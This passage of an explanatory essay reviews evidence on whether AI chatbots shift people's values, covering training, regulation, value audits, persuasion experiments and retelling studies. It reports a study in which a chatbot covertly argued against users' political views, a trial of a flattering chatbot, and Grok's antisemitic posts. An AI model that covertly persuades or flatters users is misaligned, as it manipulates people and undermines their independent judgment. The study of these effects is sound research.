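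Most children also use general chatbots more than educational ones. In the Common Sense Media survey, 38 percent had tried a learning tool such as Khanmigo, a tutor from the nonprofit Khan Academy, but only 4 percent named any educational tool as the AI they used most, while 40 percent named ChatGPT. According to McClain and colleagues, 35 percent of American teenagers have used a chatbot to edit something they wrote for school, and one in ten do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork do so in ways that hand over some of the thinking. Some schoolwork raises moral questions, and a student who hands over the thinking for an essay on whether a citizen should ever break the law loses a chance to work out how much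 obedience is worth.

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced limits on student use of generative AI, *Education Week* reported. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. But a district controls only part of a child's access. Among children who use AI, 78 percent use it on their own devices and 44 percent on a school computer or tablet. A ban can keep AI out of lessons while children still use it at home, where teachers have no say over which chatbot a child uses or how it answers.

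### Where a model's values come from

By a language model's values, researchers usually mean the priorities its answers express, whether or not the model cares about anything. Those priorities come partly from the training text. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing, so it picks up what the writers tend to praise and condemn. Communities that have written little, or little that reached the internet, contribute less.

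Developers then adjust the model using human ratings. Raters compare two answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and training pushes the first model toward answers with high predicted scores. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, the raters were about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on roughly 73 percent of comparisons. If 70 percent of raters prefer the answer that tells a boy to hear his parents out, and 30 percent prefer the one that tells him to make up his own mind, strong training toward the higher score can make the model give the first answer nearly every time. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites work showing that standard methods of this kind reduce the range of views that models express.

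Written principles can replace some of the raters' work. In a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and an AI then does much of the rating. OpenAI has a public rulebook for its models, and in December 2025 it added principles for users under 18. Under these, the model should put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, and should encourage offline relationships. Many parents would agree with both principles, but the first ranks security above self-direction, in Schwartz's terms, and a company rather than parents chose that ranking for millions of children.

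The last layer is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A school or an app maker can write one without retraining the model. A tutor's prompt might forbid it to give away answers, to encourage independent effort, and a religious school could tell its tutor to defer to scripture. This layer is the easiest to change and to get wrong. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. The company, which announced its agreement with El Salvador five months later, blamed a change to the bot's instructions that had been live for 16 hours.

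Parents have the least control over the values AI teaches. The parental controls OpenAI released in September 2025 let them set quiet hours, turn off features and reduce exposure to some kinds of content. With these controls, a mother can stop her son from using ChatGPT at midnight, but she can't set how much weight ChatGPT gives to obedience.

### Toys and the state

Both the model's developer and the toymaker can shape the values an AI toy expresses. A toymaker typically rents a model from a developer, adds a system prompt and sells the toy to parents who know nothing about the model or the prompt. In December 2025 NBC News tested several AI toys sold in the United States, including Miiloo, a plush toy from a Chinese manufacturer. Miiloo said that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China. When asked why the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, looks like Winnie the Pooh, it called the remark disrespectful.

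Journalists asked only a handful of questions, too few to show how common such answers are, and a four-year-old is unlikely to ask about Taiwan. The territorial claim is also a political position, which a child could repeat without changing which values matter most to them. The reply about the president is closer to a value, because it teaches children not to joke about leaders.

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and freedom. To check compliance, a technical standard from February 2024 requires providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering violations of those values among other risks. At least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The textbook reform that Cantoni and colleagues studied had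 similar aims, but it was introduced province by province over six years and reached students in one subject. The AI rules apply to every generative AI service offered to the public, across the whole country at once and on any subject a child asks about.

Governments elsewhere have mostly used lighter measures. A US executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order does not bind companies that make chatbots for children, but it could still affect those chatbots, because a company may not want to train one model for the government, its largest customer, and another for everyone else. Neutrality is also hard to define when a 15-year-old asks whether she should obey her parents, since almost any useful answer favors one view.

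### Whose values the answers resemble

AI models tend to sound Western unless someone specifies which values they should express. Rahman and colleagues review audits that used different lists of values, languages, personas and moral dilemmas. The audits consistently found that commercial models resemble people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. Models' answers to a revised version of Schwartz's values questionnaire also differ from those of human samples. People in WEIRD countries tend to prize independence, so a child whose family puts obedience first may well get advice that favors independence instead.

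An audit of this kind usually starts from a survey that people have already answered. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis, put items from the World Values Survey to PaLM, a Google model from 2022. She worked out how likely the model was to choose each answer, averaged over several wordings of the question, and compared the result with the spread of answers in each country. One of her yardsticks was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a model that gives answer *i* with probability *pᵢ* and a country where a share *qᵢ* of people give it, the standard form is

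*D* = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*),

which is zero when the two match and grows as they part. Say a model favors independence over obedience 80 percent of the time. Its divergence from a country that splits 75 to 25 the same way is about 0.01, and from one that splits 40 to 60 it is about 0.33.

PaLM's answers were not always close to Western ones. On whether people would object to having homosexuals as neighbors, they were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands. A model built in California can therefore be far from a liberal European country on a particular question, and "Western" at best describes its answers on average. PaLM is also several generations old, and later models have had much more training on human ratings.

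Some critics doubt that models have stable values to audit. When Johnson asked PaLM how important religion was in its life, the answer depended on whether the question used "important", "unimportant" or both, and in which order. Answers from LaMDA, another Google model of that period, varied in the same way on a question about family. A person who answered this way would seem to have no settled opinion. Rahman and colleagues accept that outputs vary with wording and can be steered, and that in everyday use they depend on the task and partly mirror the user's values. But they also cite studies in which the WEIRD lean persisted after paraphrase, translation and a change of persona.

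These findings are compatible, for much the same reason that high heritability is compatible with cultural change. Answers can vary a great deal between conversations while their average still leans in one direction. When a boy asks about a curfew, the wording of his question and his own opinions may matter more than that lean. Across millions of children, though, much of this variation would cancel out and the lean would remain.

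If a chatbot partly reflects what its user already believes, a girl from an obedient household who describes her problem in her family's terms may get some of her family's values back, while her cousin, who starts by complaining about his strict father, may get different values from the same model. The audits that Rahman and colleagues review describe only what models output, so experiments on people are needed to find out whether those outputs change either child's priorities.

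## Whether talking with AI changes people's values

Experiments show that talking with an AI system can change people's opinions. One experiment also changed how people ranked their values, but only for a few minutes. No experiment so far seems to have shown a lasting change in how people rank their values, although researchers sometimes use the word "values" for all of these outcomes.

Suppose a father asks a chatbot whether to let his 14-year-old daughter go on a weekend trip that he had meant to forbid. If he lets her go but otherwise thinks as he did before, he has changed his opinion on one issue. The conversation might also bring independence to mind, so that he would rank it above obedience on a questionnaire that evening but not the next morning. Psychologists call this activating a value. Value drift in a person requires a lasting change, such as still ranking independence higher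 a year later, when he chooses her school or considers leaving his job. An activated value can still matter a great deal for the daughter, because the values on her father's mind when he decides about the trip are most likely to guide him.

### A shift that lasted for one task

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment that Rahman and colleagues reported in September 2026. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults read a real dilemma from an online forum, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and filled in a values questionnaire. Each dilemma set a person's own interests against obligations to others. One was about a better-paid job in another city, when the poster's partner preferred to stay. In another, an 18-year-old wanted to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. In the third, a young man who helped pay his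 family's rent and cared for a younger sibling was about to move out.

Only the second round involved a conversation with AI. Three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told each model to be a "thinking partner" and not to make recommendations or advocate any values. A control group of 50 read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words, which restated considerations already in the dilemma.

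To avoid asking the same questions three times, the researchers split a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire into three sets of 19. They had checked the sets on another 100 people, whose scores on each set correlated between 0.88 and 0.97 with their scores on the whole questionnaire. Some people rate everything highly, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from his or her scores. They then calculated

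personal focus = (4*O* + 3*E*)/7 − (5*C* + 5*T*)/10.

Here *O* is openness to change, *E* is self-enhancement, *C* is conservation and *T* is self-transcendence, and the weights are the number of items for each. A score of zero means personal and social values matter equally. Someone with *O* = 0.2, *E* = −0.6, *C* = −0.3 and *T* = 0.6 scores about −0.29, which means social values matter slightly more to them. The groups' averages started between −0.29 and −0.47. A shift from obedience to independence and a shift from kindness to ambition would both raise the score.

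After the conversations, the averages of all three AI groups rose above zero. The effect of a conversation is the change in an AI group minus the change in the control group:

effect = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*B*₂ − *B*₁),

where *A* and *B* are the average scores of the AI group and the control group in the first and second rounds. It came to 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini on a six-point scale. In standard deviations (*d*) these effects range from 0.37 to 0.51, enough to move a participant from the middle of the original distribution to somewhere between the 64th and 70th percentile. Experiments that openly try to change people's values get effects of about this size, and these models had instructions not to promote anything.

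Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which covers power and achievement, so the experiment is poor evidence that chatbots lead people to value independence over obedience. Participants' ratings of self-transcendence, which covers concern for others, hardly fell. They looked lower mainly because participants gave higher ratings across the questionnaire as a whole.

By the third round, which had a new dilemma and no AI, the gap between each AI group and the control group was close to zero, ranging from −0.06 to 0.08. About two-thirds of the narrowing came from the AI groups declining, and the rest from the control group continuing to rise. A typical session lasted half an hour, so the effect disappeared within minutes.

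The conversations also did not detectably make users more alike in which values they put first. People's values can all shift in the same direction without becoming more similar. Participants' advice drew more on words and ideas from their own conversations than from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, but it was no more uniform than the control group's advice. By the third round, AI users did differ less in how sharply they ranked some values above others. The finding on convergence in priorities is imprecise. The spread in the directions of people's priorities on Schwartz's circle shrank by an estimated 5 degrees, but the experiment could reliably detect only a shrinkage of about 23 degrees or more.

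### What the control group rules out

The control group read the same dilemmas, wrote advice, answered the same questions and saw text that they knew came from an AI, so none of these things alone can explain the shift. The remaining explanation is the conversation as a whole, which took a few minutes longer than reading the text, made people put their thoughts into words, and could bring up points that the fixed text left out.

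The experiment had no group that talked the dilemma over with a person or spent the same time making notes alone, and either activity might have had the same effect. It therefore shows that a conversation with AI can briefly change how people prioritize their values, but not that its effect differs from that of a conversation with a friend. The worry about AI and value drift depends on that difference.

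Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models' Western lean explains the direction of the shift. Models from three companies moved people in nearly the same direction, which fits this explanation, but the researchers did not test it directly. All the dilemmas set people's own interests against those of others, so perhaps any long discussion of them would have drawn attention to what the person stood to gain. A better test would be to give people models with deliberately different leans and check whether people's priorities shifted to match.

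### Opinions, and verdicts on particular cases

People's opinions tend to move toward the side of an issue that a model favors. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one way or the other. The assistant affected both the opinions expressed in the posts, as rated by independent judges, and the opinions the writers reported in a survey afterward.

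Rahman and colleagues summarize later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which most participants did not notice the influence and warnings failed to prevent it. An interactive assistant also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, offers a possible reason. Writers stopped searching their memories for ideas and instead judged and built on the assistant's suggestions. If students do the same, one who might have started an essay on respect with something her grandmother used to say may start from a suggested sentence instead. She would then miss a chance to rehearse a value she had learned at home, even if she agreed with nothing the assistant wrote.

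Views on social media are attitudes, so these experiments don't show whether anyone's values changed. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) claim to have found such a change in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. Each participant then had five-minute conversations with a chatbot. For four acts, the conversation was about the act, and for four others it was about something neutral, such as cats and dogs. When discussing an act, the chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. Participants rated the acts again straight afterward and about two weeks later.

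Among the 47 people who completed the study, the average rating of acts that the chatbot had defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 who had also rated some acts below 5, the average for those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Average ratings in the neutral condition stayed about the same.

The immediate effect looks real, but the lasting effect is less certain. Someone who happens to give an unusually harsh rating one day will probably give a milder one the next time, even if nobody tries to persuade him. Because the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle, this tendency, called regression to the mean, could be mistaken for persuasion. Teng and colleagues checked for it by looking at acts in the neutral condition whose ratings had started on the same side of the scale. These ratings did not change significantly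 during the session, but over the next two weeks the harsh ones fell significantly too. So although the persuaded ratings did not bounce back, the check does not show how much lower they ended up than comparable ratings that the chatbot had left alone. The further claim that the effect grew stronger over time has little support, since the change between the end of the session and the follow-up was not statistically significant.

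It is also doubtful that these were changes in values. In one case, a father required his son to become an airline pilot like him. A participant who came to judge the father less harshly might have begun to value obedience more, or might only have thought about the pressures the father was under, which the chatbot had instructions to bring up. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by asking about new cases that involved the same value, but they repeated the original ones. Participants' views on how much punishment people deserved hardly changed, which is weak evidence against a broad shift in values.

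### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether many conversations with AI change people's opinions more than one does. They had 3,160 American voters spend four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

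The covert campaign shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In support for a payment of $1,500 a month, those shifts amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Part of the reason was that the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. This happened even though the researchers added a news story and suggested conversation topics after the first five weeks to steer people toward economics. The covert arguments also had little effect on the people they reached, estimated at about 0.07 standard deviations, or a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. This may have been because the arguments were so brief. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically gave it about 54 words, compared with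 212 in the open conversation.

Part of this contrast comes from timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but people in the covert group might have read their last argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.10. These people were not a random subset, so this is only suggestive evidence that the effect wears off.

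The results give little evidence that the effects of a few persuasive conversations add up. Weekly surveys showed no growing effect. Velez and colleagues used participants' earlier chats to predict how often the subject would come up. The third of participants with the highest predictions had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 for the third with the lowest, but their opinions didn't change more. Even so, about two conversations in eight weeks is very little exposure.

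It is hard to say whether a chatbot's lean in values would influence people more or less than its arguments for basic income did. The researchers chose basic income partly because few people have firm views on it, and people probably hold their values more firmly. But a chatbot can slip in an argument for basic income only when a conversation turns to money or work, while a lean toward independence could affect its answers about a curfew, a quarrel with a friend or a choice of school subjects. Such a lean could also arise without anyone planning it. Even when the campaign was restrained, participants rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A lean that had always been there, and that most chatbots shared, might be harder to notice.

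### Weeks with a companion, and two weeks without AI

No published trial seems to have followed users of AI companions for weeks and measured their value priorities. Existing trials mostly measure well-being and relationships. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Overall, the chats had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. The questionnaires covered topics such as loneliness, personality and views of AI, but not values.

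A larger British trial did find a change in beliefs. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal workings to make it encourage a personal bond more or less strongly. About 2,000 adults talked with one of these versions every weekday for four weeks. Those given friendlier versions ended up about 5 percentage points more inclined to believe that AI is truly conscious than those given colder ones. In a separate study, people who talked with the model only once showed no such difference a month later.

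Either accumulation or timing could explain this result. The people who had a single conversation had a month to forget it, while the others answered soon after their last one. A fair comparison would have measured both groups after the same gap. The finding is also about a belief rather than a value, and people might easily revise a belief about chatbots after using a friendly one.

Talking with AI could also change values indirectly, by taking the place of conversations with people. The best evidence comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Most participants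 used AI mainly for practical tasks. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8 percent of the two-week group mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes.

The experiment did not measure values, and all its participants were adults. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26 percent) than the two-week group (14 percent), which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, the experiment suggests that AI can reduce contact with other people even when nobody uses it for company. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which people who discussed personal matters with a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those who had a neutral one.

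Repeated use may also make people more receptive. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Repeated contact had more effect than tailored answers on how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed to them.

Evidence on minors is even thinner. No experiment seems to have measured young people's values before and after they talked with AI. In *I am here for you* (2025), about 280 adolescents judged two chatbot styles, one warm and relational and the other more transparent. They trusted the warm one somewhat more and felt considerably closer to it. Trust and closeness may make a source more influential, but the study did not measure whether the adolescents adopted any of the chatbot's values.

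### Whether small shifts fade or settle

Most effects that researchers have followed up shrink with time. In a side test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which presented it positively to some of them, and asked for their opinions again three weeks later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a longer follow-up, with a second survey of 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after an AI or a human had tried to persuade them. Only the AI's effect was still detectable. The paper also reports a separate test in which an AI system asked people to donate to charity.

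| Experiment | What the conversation changed | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | Minutes | About none |
| Velez and colleagues, side test | Attitudes to social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Attitudes | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Donations | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

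These results could mean that AI's influence fades and therefore doesn't build up. A person who talks with a chatbot every day for years might become a little more focused on herself during each conversation and return to normal later that day.

On another reading, a small part of each shift stays behind. Let *k* be the shift straight after a conversation, *s* the share of it that lasts and *n* the number of conversations. If every conversation pushes the same way and adds as much as the one before, the lasting change is

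*L* = *n* × *s* × *k*.

If *k* is 0.4 points, roughly the effect that Rahman and colleagues found, and just 1 percent of it lasts, a single conversation would leave behind only 0.004 points. One conversation a week for five years would then add up to about 1 point on the six-point scale, which is more than a standard deviation. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.37 points, some ninety times the lasting effect of one conversation. The return to normal by the next task therefore rules out a large lasting effect, but not one too small to detect that could still add up to a substantial change over many conversations.

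The formula's assumptions favor this second reading. A tenth conversation with the same lean may add much less than the first, and the results on basic income show no sign that extra exposure increases the effect. Parents and friends may push back between conversations. The lean may also vary with the topic, so that a chatbot emphasizes ambition in a question about a job and loyalty in one about a sick grandparent. If these leans point in different directions, most of their effects will cancel out.

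But changes in value priorities can last longer than a few minutes. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others still had a detectable effect four weeks later. Unlike an ordinary chat about a curfew, the exercise targeted that value directly.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that every experiment here that tracked an effect over time involved adults. The evidence favors fading in adults, as we would expect if their dispositions are settled. The same conversations might affect a 13-year-old differently, because a 13-year-old's dispositions are still forming, but there is hardly any evidence on whether the effects on children fade or last. The effects of China's new politics textbooks outlasted school, so repeated influence on teenagers can last, at least on their attitudes, though a chatbot's slant is a much weaker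 influence than a three-year course.

A trial could test whether these effects fade or partly last by giving teenagers chatbots that lean toward different values for a school year, then measuring the teenagers' values after several weeks without AI. If the effects fade, the groups should look the same by then, however much each student had used the chatbot. If part of each shift lasts, a difference should remain, and it should be larger among students assigned to use the chatbot more often, and larger in teenagers than in adults who had the same conversations. Another group would need to spend the same time talking with people, to show whether AI has any effect of its own. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset that follows 770 Italian adults through four rounds of persuasive conversations with AI, may help show whether effects on opinions build up in adults.

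The trial with teenagers would need about 1,600 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a remaining difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. It would need more if each version went to whole schools rather than individual students. Few experiments on AI have been that big, but Estonia's program, with about 20,000 students, would be large enough for one.

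## How faithfully values are copied, and what AI does to the copy

AI could change the values children inherit without persuading anyone. For example, a grandmother might write to her grandson that he must listen to his elders, and he might read a chatbot's summary instead of the letter. The advice he gets may be gentler or vaguer than hers, and will almost certainly be shorter. Traditions can survive surprisingly inaccurate copying, so whether the changes matter depends on what kind of errors the summary makes.

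### One learner and a whole generation

Transmission fidelity is how closely the value a learner adopts matches the source's. For one act of learning with two variants, such as putting obedience first or independence first, individual fidelity is 1 − *u*, where *u* is the probability that the learner adopts a different variant from the source's. Population fidelity is how closely the share of people holding each variant matches between generations. If a share *q* of adults and a share *q*′ of their children put obedience first, population fidelity is high when *q*′ is close to *q*, regardless of who copied whom.

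Suppose each child copies one adult and gets it wrong 20 percent of the time, in either direction. Then

*q*′ = *q*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *q*)*u*.

If 80 percent of adults put obedience first, only 68 percent of their children will, and after five generations the share is close to half. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others argued that copying is too inaccurate to explain why traditions last.

Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, showed that the conclusion doesn't follow. In their model, each child observes several adults, misreads each of them just as often, and adopts whichever variant seems most common. With five adults, the chance of reading any one of them as favoring obedience is still 0.68, but the chance that at least three of the five readings favor it is 0.81. The same calculation gives these shares for other cases, with ties split evenly:

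| Adults each child observes | Share putting obedience first after one generation | After five generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 52% |
| 5 | 81% | 83% |
| 10 | 87% | 97% |

Individual readings are equally inaccurate in every row. The majority rule, a form of conformist bias, corrects most of the resulting error. With ten adults it overcorrects, and the minority who prefer independence nearly disappear. The rule preserves whichever preference is common, so it preserves independence in a neighboring population where most people choose it.

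Real families fit this pattern to some degree. The German twins' values resembled their own parents' only weakly, yet the two generations broadly agreed on which values mattered most and least. Individual fidelity can also be high while the overall mix of values changes. If every child copied the same teacher perfectly, individual fidelity would be 100 percent, but the next generation would hold only that teacher's values.

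### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose we score how much people value obedience on a six-point scale, and each child copies one elder's score but typically misses by half a point, high or low. After ten generations, a family's score will typically have moved about 1.6 points. Across 10,000 separate families, the misses almost cancel, and the average moves by less than 0.02 points.

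Add a lean of 0.05 points toward leniency to every copy. No family would notice it, but after ten generations the average has fallen by half a point. In general, if each copy leans by *b* and misses at random by *σ*, then after *t* generations the average of *N* families has moved by

*b* × *t*, give or take *σ*√(*t*/*N*).

A large population makes the random part negligible and does nothing about the lean.

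Much of the error in human retelling may be the harmless kind. *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* reports an experiment on how people recall stories, in which the source's prestige and known biases toward certain kinds of content explained only about 11 percent of the variation in what people recalled. Some of the rest probably came from distraction and other accidents. But weak biases can still have a large effect eventually. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which each participant learned a miniature language from the previous participant's output. Unpredictable variation gradually vanished from the language, even though individual learners were only weakly biased against it.

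Errors that lean in one direction often move retellings from different starting points toward the same form, called an attractor. Henrich and Boyd modeled an idea as a number between 0 and 1, with an attractor at each end and learners who shift what they observe toward one of them. In their simulation each learner closed half the distance, so an idea at 0.3 moving toward 0 went to 0.15 and then to 0.075. Their example is farm contracts in Illinois, nearly all of which give the landowner either half the crop or two-thirds of it, even though the land varies widely in quality. Among values, "Obey unless you have a good reason not to, and then explain it" is hard to remember, and might become "obey" or "use your own judgment" within a few tellings.

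Attractors limit which forms survive, but they don't necessarily determine which one prevails. In the simulation, learners also had a preference, a tenth as strong as the pull of the attractors, for people whose ideas were near one end. Once ideas had collected at the two ends, that preference determined which end prevailed.

A third model from Henrich and Boyd concerns skills. Everyone tries to copy the best performer, most copies fall short by an amount *α*, and copies differ from one another by an amount *β*. Average skill changes each time by

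Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*),

where *N* is the number of learners. Variety helps, because one lucky copy gives everybody a better performer to imitate next time. If *α* is five times *β*, a group of about 83 learners is enough for skill to grow. Halve the variety and it takes about 12,400. So a technology that made copies more uniform without making them better could slow improvement. This applies to making arrows more than to ranking obedience, since learners have to be able to see who did best.

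### What happens when models retell a text

Psychologists study attractors with a laboratory version of the telephone game, in which each participant retells the previous participant's version. Researchers have since replaced the participants with language models. *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) reused five sets of material from experiments on people. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) compared six models and three kinds of instruction. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) has the longest chains.

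| Study | Task | Steps | What tended to survive | What tended to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acerbi and Stubbersfield | Summarize a story and make it shorter | 3 | Threats, social information, bad news, details that fit gender stereotypes | Neutral and positive details, details that break stereotypes |
| Perez and colleagues | Rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it | 50 | The range of positive and negative tone, when rephrasing | Rude language; often the original length and difficulty |
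| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Pass on the important parts | 100 | Places, sums of money, anger, anxiety, joy | Hedges, quotations, rival viewpoints, disgust |

Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that summaries by the January 2023 version of ChatGPT had much the same biases as people's. The summaries favored details that fit a stereotype by about 6 percentage points in the share retained, and threats by about 52 points. One story mentioned a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her, and the summaries mostly described him as robbing her. A model has no evolved alertness to danger, so the researchers trace these biases to the human writing it learned from. The study ran only five chains for each story.

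Perez and colleagues worked out a way to measure attractors. They fitted a straight line predicting a property of the final text from the same property of the original:

final = *I* + *s* × original.

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads toward a fixed point at *I*/(1 − *s*), and the closer *s* is to zero, the faster it converges. Suppose *I* = 0.45 and *s* = 0.25 on a scale of tone from −1 (bleak) to 1 (cheerful). After one pass, a stern letter at −0.4 would move to 0.35 and a glowing one at 0.8 would move to 0.65. Further passes would bring both closer to 0.6.

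Every model, task and property showed some attraction. It was weakest when models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they continued it. However, if the final texts were random and unrelated to the originals, *s* would be zero and the measure would wrongly indicate a perfectly strong attractor. Rudeness scores did converge, to a narrow peak near zero. For length, some models drifted toward longer texts and others toward shorter ones, so attractors are specific to a model and task rather than common to AI in general.

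Ghafouri and Ferrara ran each of their texts through 100 chains using Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They tracked 26 details in a news article about a library renovation. About nine survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. Ten texts about artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, and all ended up moderately confident. An essay setting out three views of data privacy kept, on average, fewer than one of them, and language about frameworks and key principles replaced what was lost.

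The results on emotion bear most directly on values, because people often show what they care about through what disgusts or frightens them. One post expressed moral disgust, and after 100 steps only 4 percent of its retellings still conveyed mainly disgust, while 61 percent conveyed hope. Anxiety survived in 96 percent of chains, but when the researchers then told the model to share the message with a human reader, a single rewrite cut that to 27 percent and made most of the anxious posts hopeful.

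This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 experiment, in which bad news survived. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, a third comparison of retellings, found that emotions stayed stable. Some of the disagreement comes from what each team measured, since a summary can keep the theft but drop the outrage about it. The models also came from different years, and later training may have made the newer ones more soothing. Any claim that AI makes traditions darker or sweeter should therefore specify the model and the date.

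AI will rewrite few family letters as many as 100 times, so the first rewrite matters more than the later ones. Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that most of the change happened in the first step. *From 'May' to 'Is' (2026)*, which studied how models alter expressions of certainty, found the same in one of its sets of texts. But Perez and colleagues found that many properties kept changing well after the first step, especially in less constrained tasks.

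How well a model preserves meaning also depends on its instructions. In one experiment, models were told to pass on a rumor as accurately as possible. When *The PIMMUR Principles (2025)* repeated the experiment without that instruction, the meaning decayed faster. However, *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models (2026)* cites evidence of distortion even when the prompt asks a model to preserve meaning.

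### An early warning from GPT-3

*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) looks specifically at values. It reports tests from 2021 on OpenAI's GPT-3, a model that no longer exists and had at that time received little of the later training that shapes a chatbot's answers. The researchers chose laws, speeches and philosophical works from their own countries and asked GPT-3 to summarize them, usually requesting six summaries of each English text.

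An Australian firearms law describes owning a gun as a privilege that depends on public safety. One summary warned that the law would lead to confiscation and end the right to self-defense, and urged Australians to contact their representatives. In Schwartz's terms, the law ranked security above self-direction, and the summary reversed that ranking. A feminist argument by Simone de Beauvoir became dating advice, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel became a case for controlling immigration.

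The values in documents from the United Nations and its cultural agency, UNESCO, changed less. Johnson and colleagues suggest that wording negotiated among many countries resists this kind of change. That is plausible, but these documents may also have been closer to the model's training data. The researchers chose their examples as illustrations and counted a shift in even one of six summaries as meaningful, so the study can't show how often values changed. It also tested an older model. A current chatbot would be unlikely to tell Australians to lobby against their gun laws, and its changes of emphasis would be harder to spot.

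### A scripture, a grandmother and an archive

No experiment seems to have tested how well AI passes on a family's or a religion's values. The three tasks Perez and colleagues used are a rough guide, because they differ in how much freedom they give the model.

When a girl asks an AI tutor to explain the commandment to honor her parents, the tutor rephrases it, which leaves AI the least room to change the value. The tutor may still soften a command into a suggestion, or reduce centuries of argument among commentators to four key principles. But the scripture itself doesn't change. If each generation retained 80 percent of what the last one told it, about a third of an oral tradition would remain after five generations. If each generation instead went back to the written text, it would retain 80 percent every time. The tutor's errors build up only if people stop reading the original and start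 teaching from the paraphrase.

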